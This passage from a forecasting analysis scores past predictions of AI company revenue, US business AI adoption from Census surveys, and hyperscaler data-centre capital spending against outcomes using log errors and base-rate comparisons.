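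The scenario's valuation forecast was too high, while its revenue forecast was slightly too low. The scenario has AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, when OpenAI's latest valuation was $300 billion. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October. The log errors were +0.11 for revenue and −0.51 for valuation. The valuation error depends heavily on the timing of funding rounds, because a private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money.

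A conference audience also underestimated revenue and overestimated a valuation. *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey* reports forecasts for the end of 2026 from more than 300 people, mostly founders of AI companies and investors. Their median forecast for OpenAI's run rate was $30 billion, but the actual run rate had reached $50 billion by September. Their median forecast for Nvidia's valuation was $6 trillion, and on 20 November the valuation was $3.03 trillion. The valuation error (−0.68) was somewhat larger than the revenue error (+0.51).

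In February, analysts writing for the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) forecast 2026 revenue of nearly $40 billion for OpenAI and $15–20 billion for Anthropic. The OpenAI forecast looks reasonable so far, since the run rates imply 2026 revenue of at least about $37 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the year had already passed $20 billion by the end of September. Its run rate was already $14 billion in February, so the analysts were allowing for little further growth.

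The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (*LEAP*) is the most carefully designed panel but offers the least evidence on revenue. It repeatedly surveys 339 AI experts together with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate geopolitical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The published highlights of the late-2025 round, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, contain a forecast of valuation per employee instead of revenue. The median expert expected valuation per employee at the top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030.

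For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. The upper figure is 1.6 times the lower one, compared with 1.9 times in the Harvard group's revenue forecast over a similar horizon. The experts were therefore at least as confident about a ratio that depends on investors' mood as the Harvard students were about revenue. The ratio is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when investors become more enthusiastic and when companies cut staff.

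### Which way the errors ran

The end-of-2026 outcomes below are the latest available run rates. If revenue keeps rising until December, the positive errors will grow.

| Forecast | Amount | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The companies' own plans** | | | |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | $1 billion | $0.9–1.0 billion | −0.11 to 0 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025, converted from the yearly plan | $18–21 billion | $20 billion | −0.05 to +0.11 |
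| OpenAI, end of 2026 | $44 billion | $50 billion | +0.13 |
| Anthropic, end of 2026, low case | $27 billion | $81 billion | +1.10 |
| Anthropic, end of 2026, high case | $36 billion | $81 billion | +0.81 |
| Anthropic, revenue for April–June 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | +0.06 |
| **Outsiders, three companies, end of 2025** | | | |
| Survey of 317 people, winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.64 |
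| Seven online forecasters, December 2024 | $15.7 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.66 |
| Nine online forecasters, February 2025 | $18.2 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.51 |
| **Outsiders, single companies** | | | |
| *AI 2027*, leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | +0.11 |
| *AI 2027*, leading company, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion | +0.39 |
| Conference audience, OpenAI, end of 2026 | $30 billion | $50 billion | +0.51 |
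| Analysts, Anthropic's revenue for 2026 | $15–20 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months | +0.51 to +0.79 |

Nearly all the forecasts were too low, and none was much too high. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI was, or how soon it would replace human workers, still all underestimated revenue.

The table has fewer independent results than rows, because three rows are answers to one question about one outcome, and five depend on how fast Anthropic grew in 2026. *AI 2027*'s result for 2026 also depends on how revenue is counted. Anthropic had passed $55 billion by July, but OpenAI, which counts revenue more strictly, was still at $50 billion in September.

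### Extrapolating each company separately

The forecasters would have done better by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep growing at their recent rates. According to AI Digest's notes, OpenAI's run rate grew from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $18.4 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic's went from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or about 6.3-fold a year, which would take it to $6.3 billion a year later. Adding xAI's $0.1 billion gives a total of $24.8 billion, with a log error of 0.20, less than a third of the survey's.

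The rule needs to be applied to each company separately. When one company grows faster than another, it makes up a larger share of their combined revenue, so the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's does. If OpenAI starts at $5.5 billion and grows 3.4-fold a year, while Anthropic starts at $0.9 billion and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.3-fold in the first year and 5.5-fold in the second. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, but tripling the correct total of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

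Epoch AI fitted a steady exponential trend to each company's run rate and found growth of 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold a year for Anthropic. The fits were very close, though Epoch AI warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get larger and that its error ranges covered only noise in the data. OpenAI's trend, extended from $20 billion at the end of 2025, gives $50 billion by the end of September 2026, which matches the reported figure. Epoch AI's earlier baseline for OpenAI, which projected just over $20 billion by December 2025, was also accurate.

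For Anthropic, the trend gives revenue of $34 billion at the end of July 2026 and $61 billion at the end of October. The actual figures were $65 billion and $81 billion, so the log error fell from 0.63 to 0.28. Anthropic's revenue rose far above its trend in the first half of the year, and the gap has narrowed since.

Forecasters who adjusted to the boom may now be predicting too much growth instead of too little. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumed that Anthropic's revenue growth would slow from tenfold a year but put its current pace at five- to sevenfold. At that pace, revenue of $65 billion at the end of July would have become $97–106 billion by the end of October. It reached $81 billion, which gives a log error between −0.18 and −0.27 and means that revenue grew at a pace of only about 2.4-fold a year. However, the update was assuming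 a pace of growth, not forecasting revenue for a particular date, and three months is a short test.

### Why base rates gave such poor forecasts

The growth of earlier companies gave strong reasons not to expect growth this fast. Chan and colleagues had shown that few companies keep growing unusually fast for five years, and in Mauboussin and Callahan's records, companies with OpenAI's starting sales grew by an average of 7% a year. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $5.2 billion in 2029. Growth three standard deviations above the average would bring it to about $19 billion, a level that OpenAI's run rate passed at the end of 2025, four years early.

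The failure came partly from comparing OpenAI with the public companies in the records, most of which had been selling for many years by the time they reached $2–5 billion in revenue. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, its main product, only at the end of 2022. You and Bye agree that growth above 100% a year is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue, so comparing OpenAI only with young technology companies would have helped, but not nearly enough.

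Base rates did quite well for most AI developers. According to You and Bye, every company devoted to developing AI models other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Chinese laboratories and France's Mistral, had a run rate below $1 billion as of late 2025. A 2023 forecast that most AI developers would stay small would therefore have been right. It would have been useless for predicting the industry's total revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic earned nearly all of it. People now ask about those two companies because they grew so fast.

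A forecaster should also give a base rate less weight as evidence about the particular company comes in. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of being exceptional. An exceptional company has a 50% chance of tripling its revenue in any year, and an ordinary one has a 1% chance. After one tripling, the chance that the company is exceptional rises to 34%, and after two it is 96%. These numbers are invented, and a real company's chance of tripling changes as it grows. But OpenAI's run rate more than tripled in both 2023 and 2024, so by 2025 the average company was no longer a sensible starting point.

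The base-rate forecast for 2029 could still prove more accurate than it looks today. To get from September's run rate of $50 billion to its own projection of $145 billion for 2029, OpenAI would need to grow about 47% a year, compared with the original 108%. The evidence that large companies rarely grow even that fast is as strong as it was before.

### Better models or more customers

You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because the models improve or because existing models spread to more customers, which they call diffusion. The answer affects forecasts because diffusion usually slows after a few years, when most of the likely customers have signed up. Growth from better models can continue for as long as the models improve.

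They say 2026 may be a one-off jump. Late in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and around that time AI systems that write software on their own became good enough for many companies to pay for. OpenAI had a similar jump earlier. It earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from GPT-3, then reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the technology useful to far more people. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. If coding is another such step, growth should slow again until AI becomes good enough for some other large kind of work, such as most office jobs.

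Alternatively, these steps may continue, each bringing in a new group of customers before growth from the previous group runs out. You and Bye do not choose between the two possibilities, but they point out that revenue cannot keep tripling every year for long in either case. At that pace, the two companies' revenue would match the size of the current world economy in about six years, so growth must slow well before then unless AI has transformed the economy.

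The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* tries to forecast revenue from AI capability instead of time. It measures capability with an index that combines many tests, and estimates that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points the index has risen. But the index has also risen by about 15 points a year, so forecasts based on capability and forecasts based on the calendar have given the same answer so far, and past data cannot show which is right. The two will differ only when models start to improve faster or more slowly. Even then, prices and the computing power available to serve customers will also affect revenue, as the update acknowledges.

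It is also unclear from Anthropic's latest figures whether its growth is slowing. Its run rate grew at an annualized pace of about 1.7-fold in August and September and 4.9-fold in October. The company warned in its filing that this growth would slow, possibly sharply. A forecaster using only the August and September figures would have concluded that the slowdown had begun, but growth picked up sharply in October, though it remained well below the tenfold pace of 2025.

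## Forecasts of AI adoption by businesses and the public

US businesses have forecast their own use of AI more accurately than outsiders forecast the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Every two weeks since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a sample of businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in the next six months. Comparing each forecast with the use businesses report six months later shows how accurate it was.

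The questions are part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel at a time, so each business receives the questions every 12 weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 16% answered in the early rounds. The Bureau weights the answers to represent all US businesses with employees. The Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks.

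### Expected and actual use

Bonney and colleagues published the first forecasts. The 2025 figures come from Malik's *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025), Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), which gives the numbers behind Allen's charts. The 2026 figures for actual use come from a copy of the Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The last forecast is inferred from Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), which reports that use in early November was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

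| Forecast made | Use at the time | Expected in six months | Outcome | Log error | Log error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | −0.15 | +0.38 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.7% | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Start of 2025 | – | 9% | 9% | 0 | – |
| April 2025 | 7% | 11% | 10% | −0.10 | +0.36 |
| September 2025 | 10% | 14% | None: the question changed | – | – |
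| December 2025 | 18% | 21% | 21% | 0 | +0.15 |
| May 2026 | 19.5% | 22.7% | 25.0% | +0.10 | +0.25 |

Some of the dates match only roughly. The outcome for September 2023 is from five months later, and the one for February 2024 is from about seven months later. The starting level of roughly 5.7% is an inference from Allen's report that use grew by 68%, or 3.9 points, in the year to September 2025.

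The businesses beat the "no change" forecast in four of the five cases where the comparison is possible. Their largest log error was 0.15, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for the outsiders who forecast AI companies' revenue for the end of 2025. But the outsiders were forecasting about twice as far ahead, and revenue was growing much faster than the share of businesses using AI. The businesses were also partly describing their own plans.

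Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, made the same comparison in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, using all the survey rounds up to 2026. They found that adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. On average, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly between industries, according to the bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. A 2-point error is proportionally larger when few businesses use AI. The log error is 0.34 if the forecast is 5% and the outcome is 7%, but 0.08 if the forecast is 25% and the outcome is 27%.

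Highfill and Samuels suggest that businesses may be learning to predict their own AI use, but say that confirming this will take more years of data. The latest outcome is evidence against this, because the 2.3-point miss is the largest in the table. TechInformed reported that businesses in finance and professional services had already underestimated their growth in the first half of 2026.

It is unclear whether the forecasts gave early warning when adoption sped up. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, reports that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until early 2025. On those dates, extrapolating from actual use would have missed the change. But Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the same data and dated the acceleration in actual use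 to August 2024. If so, expectations rose at the same time as use and gave no warning. Poleg calls the date exploratory because the method selects the best-fitting breakpoint.

The Bureau's method of calculating expected use can also cause errors. It counts only the businesses that answer "yes", but a business that sees a 40% chance of using AI will probably answer "no" or "do not know". In the winter of 2023–24, 22.9% of businesses did not know whether they would use AI in six months. If a tenth of them had used it and all the others had done as they expected, actual use would have been 2.3 percentage points above the forecast.

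### Two changes of wording

In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions" instead of in producing goods or services. A shop that used AI only to write advertisements could now answer "yes". Reported use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, and almost all of the increase came from the new wording. Allen found that the effect varied by industry, with reported use rising by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, where it was already much higher.

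The change made it impossible to score the last forecasts made under the old wording. In September 2025, 14% of businesses expected to be using AI in production by March 2026. In March, about 19% reported using it in any business function, but nobody knows how many were using it in production. Comparing the two figures would give a log error of about +0.3, although the forecast may have been correct or too high.

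The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The new wording says that the technology was formerly called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Reported use changed little, from 24.6% in the last survey before the change to 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. After the change, 13.9% of businesses did not know whether they used the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), compared with 10–11% at the end of 2025. No one has shown that the new name caused the increase.

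Small changes in reported AI use can be misleading even when the survey wording stays the same. Reported use fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two consecutive surveys in early 2026, then recovered. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show adoption declining among large companies. Willison updated it a year later and found that AI use among businesses with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

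In early November 2026, 25% of US businesses used AI, and Lichtenberg reports that 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. If use instead rises by as much as it did in the previous six months, it will reach 30.5%.

### Why other surveys give higher figures

Other surveys put AI use far above a quarter, mainly because they count different things.

| Survey | Date | Who counts | What counts as use | Result |
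|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | November 2026 | Businesses | Any business function, past two weeks | 25% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | Workers at those businesses | Any business function, past two weeks | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed's survey of executives | November 2025 | Workers at those businesses | Any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers | Generative AI for their own job | 41% (12% daily) |
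| Gallup | July–September 2026 | Employees | At least a few times a year | 53% (16% daily) |
| McKinsey | 2024 | Companies worldwide, many of them large | At least one business function | 78% |

The employment-weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that only 18% of businesses were using AI in the same months. Allen reports the Atlanta Fed and Real-Time Population Survey figures, and Malik reports the McKinsey figure. Gallup published its results in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

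Correct measures of AI adoption in the same economy can differ widely, partly because large businesses employ so many of the workers. Only 0.9% of US businesses have 250 or more employees, but they account for 56% of employment. For example, an economy might have 99 businesses with 10 workers each and one with 1,000. If the large business and 20 of the small ones use AI, a survey of businesses would show 21% adoption. Weighted by employment, the figure would be 60%, because those businesses employ 1,200 of the 1,990 workers. If half of their workers use AI themselves, a survey of workers would show 30% adoption, and if a quarter of those users use it every day, daily use would be 7.5%.

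McKinsey's respondents did not come from typical businesses. Malik notes that 42% of them worked at companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. An even sharper contrast appears in the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It states that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, when the Census figure was about 24%. The higher figure appears to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses and whose customers may not be typical.

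Use can also be widespread but light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of their businesses used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

AI use has spread further among the public than among businesses. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of US adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025. The share of workers using it at work was about 33% in August 2024 and 31% that November. A forecaster with only those two readings might have predicted a further decline, but the share had risen to 41% by November 2025.

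### The S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The usual formula for this S shape is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. Use grows at a proportional rate of r(1 − N/K). When few people use the technology, N/K is close to zero and growth is almost exponential, whatever the ceiling is. Forecasters can therefore estimate r well from early data, but not K.

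In the example below, both technologies start at 1% adoption and grow at almost the same rate at first, but one has a ceiling of 30% and the other 90%.

| Year | Ceiling 30%, r = 0.64 | Ceiling 90%, r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 73.7% |

The curves stay within 0.1 points of each other for three years, a gap much smaller than the noise in the Census survey. A forecaster with those three years of data would know the growth rate to within about 7% but could not tell which ceiling was right. A forecast for the following year would be fairly accurate, but one for year 10 could be wrong by a factor of 2.6.

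The ceiling on adoption is easier to estimate once growth slows. On a logistic curve, the yearly gain in percentage points is greatest when use reaches half the ceiling. AI use among US businesses rose by 2.2 points between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, and by 5.5 points over the next six months. If adoption is following a logistic curve, it has probably not reached half its ceiling, which would put the ceiling above 50%.

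That inference depends on a single year of noisy data and assumes a fixed ceiling on adoption. In *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, Garcia Luna (2026) reports that most businesses that don't plan to use AI say it doesn't apply to their work. Taken at face value, this suggests a fairly low ceiling, but the ceiling may rise if businesses change their minds as AI improves.

Earlier technologies spread at such different speeds that they are little help in forecasting how fast AI will spread. Goldschlag notes that the share of employed US adults who used a computer at work took 13 years to rise from 25% to 50%, while the share of adults on social media rose from 5% to over 40% in five years. Half of US businesses would be using AI by 2039 if adoption grew at the computer's pace, or by early 2029 if it continued at the pace of the past six months.

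### When adoption and revenue part

The share of US businesses using AI rose 1.27-fold, from 17.7% at the end of 2025 to 22.4% in early August 2026. Over about the same period, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold. If all their revenue had come from US businesses, spending per business using AI would have had to rise about 2.8-fold, and the spread of AI to more businesses would account for less than a fifth of the growth on a log scale. This is only a rough guide because the two companies also sell to consumers and to customers abroad, but the number of US businesses using AI grew too little to explain much of the revenue growth.

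A few heavy users can cause AI spending and adoption to grow at very different rates. Suppose 180 out of 1,000 businesses use AI. Of these, 175 spend $1,000 a month each and five software companies spend $200,000 each, for a monthly total of $1.175 million. If the five software companies triple their spending, the total rises 2.7-fold and adoption stays at 18%. If 50 more businesses start spending $1,000 a month instead, adoption rises to 23% but total spending rises by only 4%.

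Allen similarly argues that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI, even if most businesses use little or none. The Census survey counts a business that opens a free chatbot once in two weeks the same as one that runs thousands of AI agents all day, so a forecaster could correctly predict the share of businesses using AI and still badly underestimate revenue.

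## Forecasts of data-centre spending and the computing power it buys

Analysts underestimated the hyperscalers' capital spending by almost the same proportion in each year from 2024 to 2026. Companies announce much of this spending in advance, so it should be easier to forecast than AI revenue.

A fair test of a spending forecast must use the same companies and the same definition of capex in every year. Epoch AI compared company filings and found that Microsoft's capex figure includes finance leases, which are in effect purchases on credit, while Alphabet's includes only cash payments. *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) put total 2025 capex for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple at $383 billion. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which includes finance leases, put it at $416 billion even without Apple.

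The table below covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. To keep the definition of spending constant, each forecast in it applies analysts' predicted growth to the previous year's actual spending. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that the consensus implied growth of about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025. Otto's figures imply 31% for 2026. Actual spending comes from The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) for the first row and from Platformonomics for later years. The companies' latest guidance for 2026 comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

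| Year | Analysts' forecast | Outcome | Log error | Log error of "same growth as last year" | Log error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $181 billion | $246 billion | +0.31 | +0.52 | +0.49 |
| 2025 | $301 billion | $416 billion | +0.32 | +0.02 | +0.51 |
| 2026 | $545 billion | $720–740 billion (guidance) | +0.28 to +0.31 | +0.04 to +0.07 | +0.55 to +0.58 |

The groups of companies behind the predicted growth rates differ slightly, but dollar forecasts for these four companies fell short by a similar margin. Capital Group estimated $189 billion for 2024. In November 2024 Morgan Stanley forecast about $300 billion for 2025, according to Business Insider's *Big Tech is going wild on AI spending next year and beyond* (2024). Forecasts for single companies were further off. S&P Global's *Big Tech Earnings Reviews* (2025) puts that month's consensus for 2025 at $58.7 billion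 for Alphabet, $50.7 billion for Meta and $85 billion for Amazon. Alphabet spent $91.5 billion, Meta $72.2 billion and Amazon $134.7 billion.

Analysts' errors were nearly all downward bias, with very little scatter. Raising the January 2026 consensus by 37%, the average correction needed in the previous two years, would have given a forecast of about $745 billion, just above the companies' latest guidance.

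Forecasting that capex would grow at the previous year's rate worked even better in 2025 and 2026, but it failed badly in 2024. Hyperscaler capex fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, so this method predicted another small fall just as the boom began. It would presumably fail again in the year the boom ends. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* fitted a longer trend of about 70% growth a year, which gave $770 billion in 2026 for the four companies and Oracle. By August 2026, actual spending for the first half of the year plus analysts' estimates for the second came to $799 billion.

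Analysts probably kept underestimating capex partly because they stay close to what companies tell them, and companies tell them little. In early 2024 Amazon declined to give a figure for the year and Google said only that its capex would be "notably larger", Bisnow reported. Analysts' first estimates have also long been too low. Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that analysts raised their early capex estimates by an average of 33% over the past decade. They had already raised their estimates for 2027 by 183%.

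Goldman Sachs pointed out the pattern in December 2025, when the consensus forecast for 2026 spending was $527 billion, and suggested that the total could be as much as $200 billion higher. By August 2026 the consensus had reached $794 billion, $67 billion above the top of Goldman's range.

### One year's spending, forecast from different distances

Forecasts of the four companies' capex for 2026 improved greatly as the year approached.

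| Date | Forecast for 2026 | Log error, if the outcome is $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Morgan Stanley | $336.5 billion | +0.77 |
| August 2025, consensus | $402 billion | +0.60 |
| January 2026, consensus growth rate | $545 billion | +0.29 |
| Early 2026, company guidance | at least $640 billion | up to +0.13 |
| July 2026, company guidance | $720–745 billion | −0.02 to +0.01 |

The August 2025 figure comes from Nguyen and Bary's *A $400 billion bonanza?*, which quotes analysts at Roth Capital Partners calling it "conservative". Part of the figure's error may come from leaving out finance leases.

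Most of the improvement in early 2026 came in the weeks when the companies reported results and announced plans. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that analysts added $127 billion to their estimates during that round of results. The analysts were mostly repeating what the companies had just told them.

The companies' own guidance was also too low, though by less. In early 2025 they expected to spend more than $320 billion that year, and they spent $416 billion. Guidance can be wrong even a few months ahead. Amazon said in October 2024 that it would spend $75 billion that year, but it spent $83.9 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). By October 2026, most of that year's spending was known. The four companies had spent over $515 billion in nine months, including $210 billion in the third quarter, and another quarter like that would bring the year's total to $725 billion.

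### The forecast for 2027

In June 2026 the consensus forecast for 2027 was $920 billion. Ryan Hammond of Goldman Sachs thought this too cautious and, according to 龙, produced two higher figures. His base case assumes that the extra investment in AI infrastructure reaches 2–3% of GDP, as investment in railways and cars did in earlier booms. His high case is the most he estimates the companies could fund with their own cash and by borrowing in the market for safer corporate bonds.

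Other forecasters later published larger totals, but for different groups of companies. In August, Morgan Stanley forecast that global cloud-computing capital expenditure would reach $1.2 trillion in 2027 (金融界, *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元*, 2026). In October, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that hyperscalers' capital expenditure would exceed $1.5 trillion that year (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

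| Date | Forecast | Companies | 2027 capex | Growth over 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Consensus | US hyperscalers | $920 billion | 22% |
| June | Goldman Sachs, base case | US hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | 45% |
| June | Goldman Sachs, high case | US hyperscalers | $1.4 trillion | 89% |
| August | Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies worldwide | $1.2 trillion | 30% |
| October | TrendForce | Five US and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
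| October | Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | about $1 trillion | 37% |

TrendForce's total is the largest, but its nine companies were already spending $957 billion in 2026, and growth is much faster in Goldman's high case. Much of the increase in the dollar figures from June to October came from adding companies, so those figures alone don't show that expectations rose steadily.

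All the forecasts except Goldman's high case show growth slowing from the roughly 75% that the four companies' guidance implies for 2026. In 2025 the research firm Dell'Oro also predicted, as Converge Digest reported, that growth in data-centre capex would slow in 2026, but growth sped up instead.

The consensus forecast reported by Vanguard stays between about $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Analysts may expect spending to level off, but their forecasts could also be flat because they have no guidance for those years.

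Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a very different forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that predicted human-level AI by about 2027. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates the 2026 figure at about $1 trillion, so one of the boldest forecasts of 2024 was about half the later estimate, a log error of +0.69.

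Aschenbrenner's forecast of $2 trillion of AI investment in 2028 no longer looks extreme. Goldman Sachs economists expect AI investment of 1.4% of world output that year, or about $1.7 trillion if output grows by 5% a year. The forecasts differ more for 2030. Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion for that year alone exceeds the $7.6 trillion that Goldman projected in March 2026 for the whole period from 2026 to 2031.

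### Dollars and computing power

TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth at the nine companies it tracks from 50% to 60%, mainly because servers were getting more expensive, parts were short and some suppliers wanted payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). The extra ten percentage points amount to about $96 billion. Spending more because prices have risen adds no computing power, and equipment paid for in advance may not arrive until a later year.

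EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that AI server revenue will rise 92%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, while shipments rise almost 36%. The average price would therefore rise about 41%, which accounts for slightly more than half of the revenue growth on a log scale. Some of that price increase pays for more powerful machines, so computing power will probably grow faster than the number of servers.

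Price changes also distort the forecasting record. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Amazon raised its 2026 guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips cost more. A forecaster who had predicted Amazon's purchases exactly, but at the old prices, would still have a log error of +0.10. In October, Microsoft cut its expected spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, so the cut is not evidence of weaker demand.

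Goldman's March projection includes the assumptions needed to turn dollars into chips. An Nvidia chip of the Rubin generation costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20%, making 3.6 kilowatts. Data centres cost $15 million per megawatt and new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt. If both apply to the full 3.6 kilowatts, the cost per chip is:

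$80,500 + 3.6 × $15,000 + 3.6 × $2,500 = $143,500

At that cost, $100 billion buys about 700,000 chips, which draw 2.5 gigawatts. If the price of the chip and server rises by 20%, the same money buys about 10% fewer chips.

Epoch AI avoids the price problem by counting chips and converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same computing power. It reports that, by this measure, the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Forecasts of their spending therefore leave out more than a quarter of the total.

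Epoch AI's projections of computing power have held up better than analysts' projections of spending. In May 2024 it estimated that the computing used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Growth at that rate would bring the total to between about 5 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ by July 2025. Epoch AI put Grok 4, which xAI released that month, at about 5 × 10²⁶. These estimates are rough because the companies rarely publish the figures. Not every new model follows the trend, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5.

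*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether limits on power, chips, data or the speed of connections between chips would stop the growth in computing power used for training. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would likely be feasible by 2030. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 requires only threefold growth a year from Grok 4's level. The study also considered single sites with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power feasible by 2030. Developers were already building a gigawatt-scale site in Abilene, Texas, by late 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), so the lower end of that range looks too cautious.

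### Why the first year is easier

Hyperscalers sign contracts for chips, buildings and electricity long before they pay for them. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The four hyperscalers and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion, and Alphabet's part of that total was nearly eight times what it had been a year earlier, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026).

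These totals make a sudden stop in spending in 2027 unlikely, but they can't be converted directly into a figure for next year's capex because they include energy and leases that run for many years. Goldman's economists also watch early signs such as shipments of chipmaking equipment to Taiwan and South Korea and the price of renting AI chips. In August, all of these were near the top of their range since 2022.

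To forecast spending that companies have not yet contracted, a forecaster has to predict what managers will believe about future profits. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer found signs that managers extrapolate from recent profits. A capex forecast for 2029 therefore depends on how profitable AI will look to managers in 2027 or 2028.

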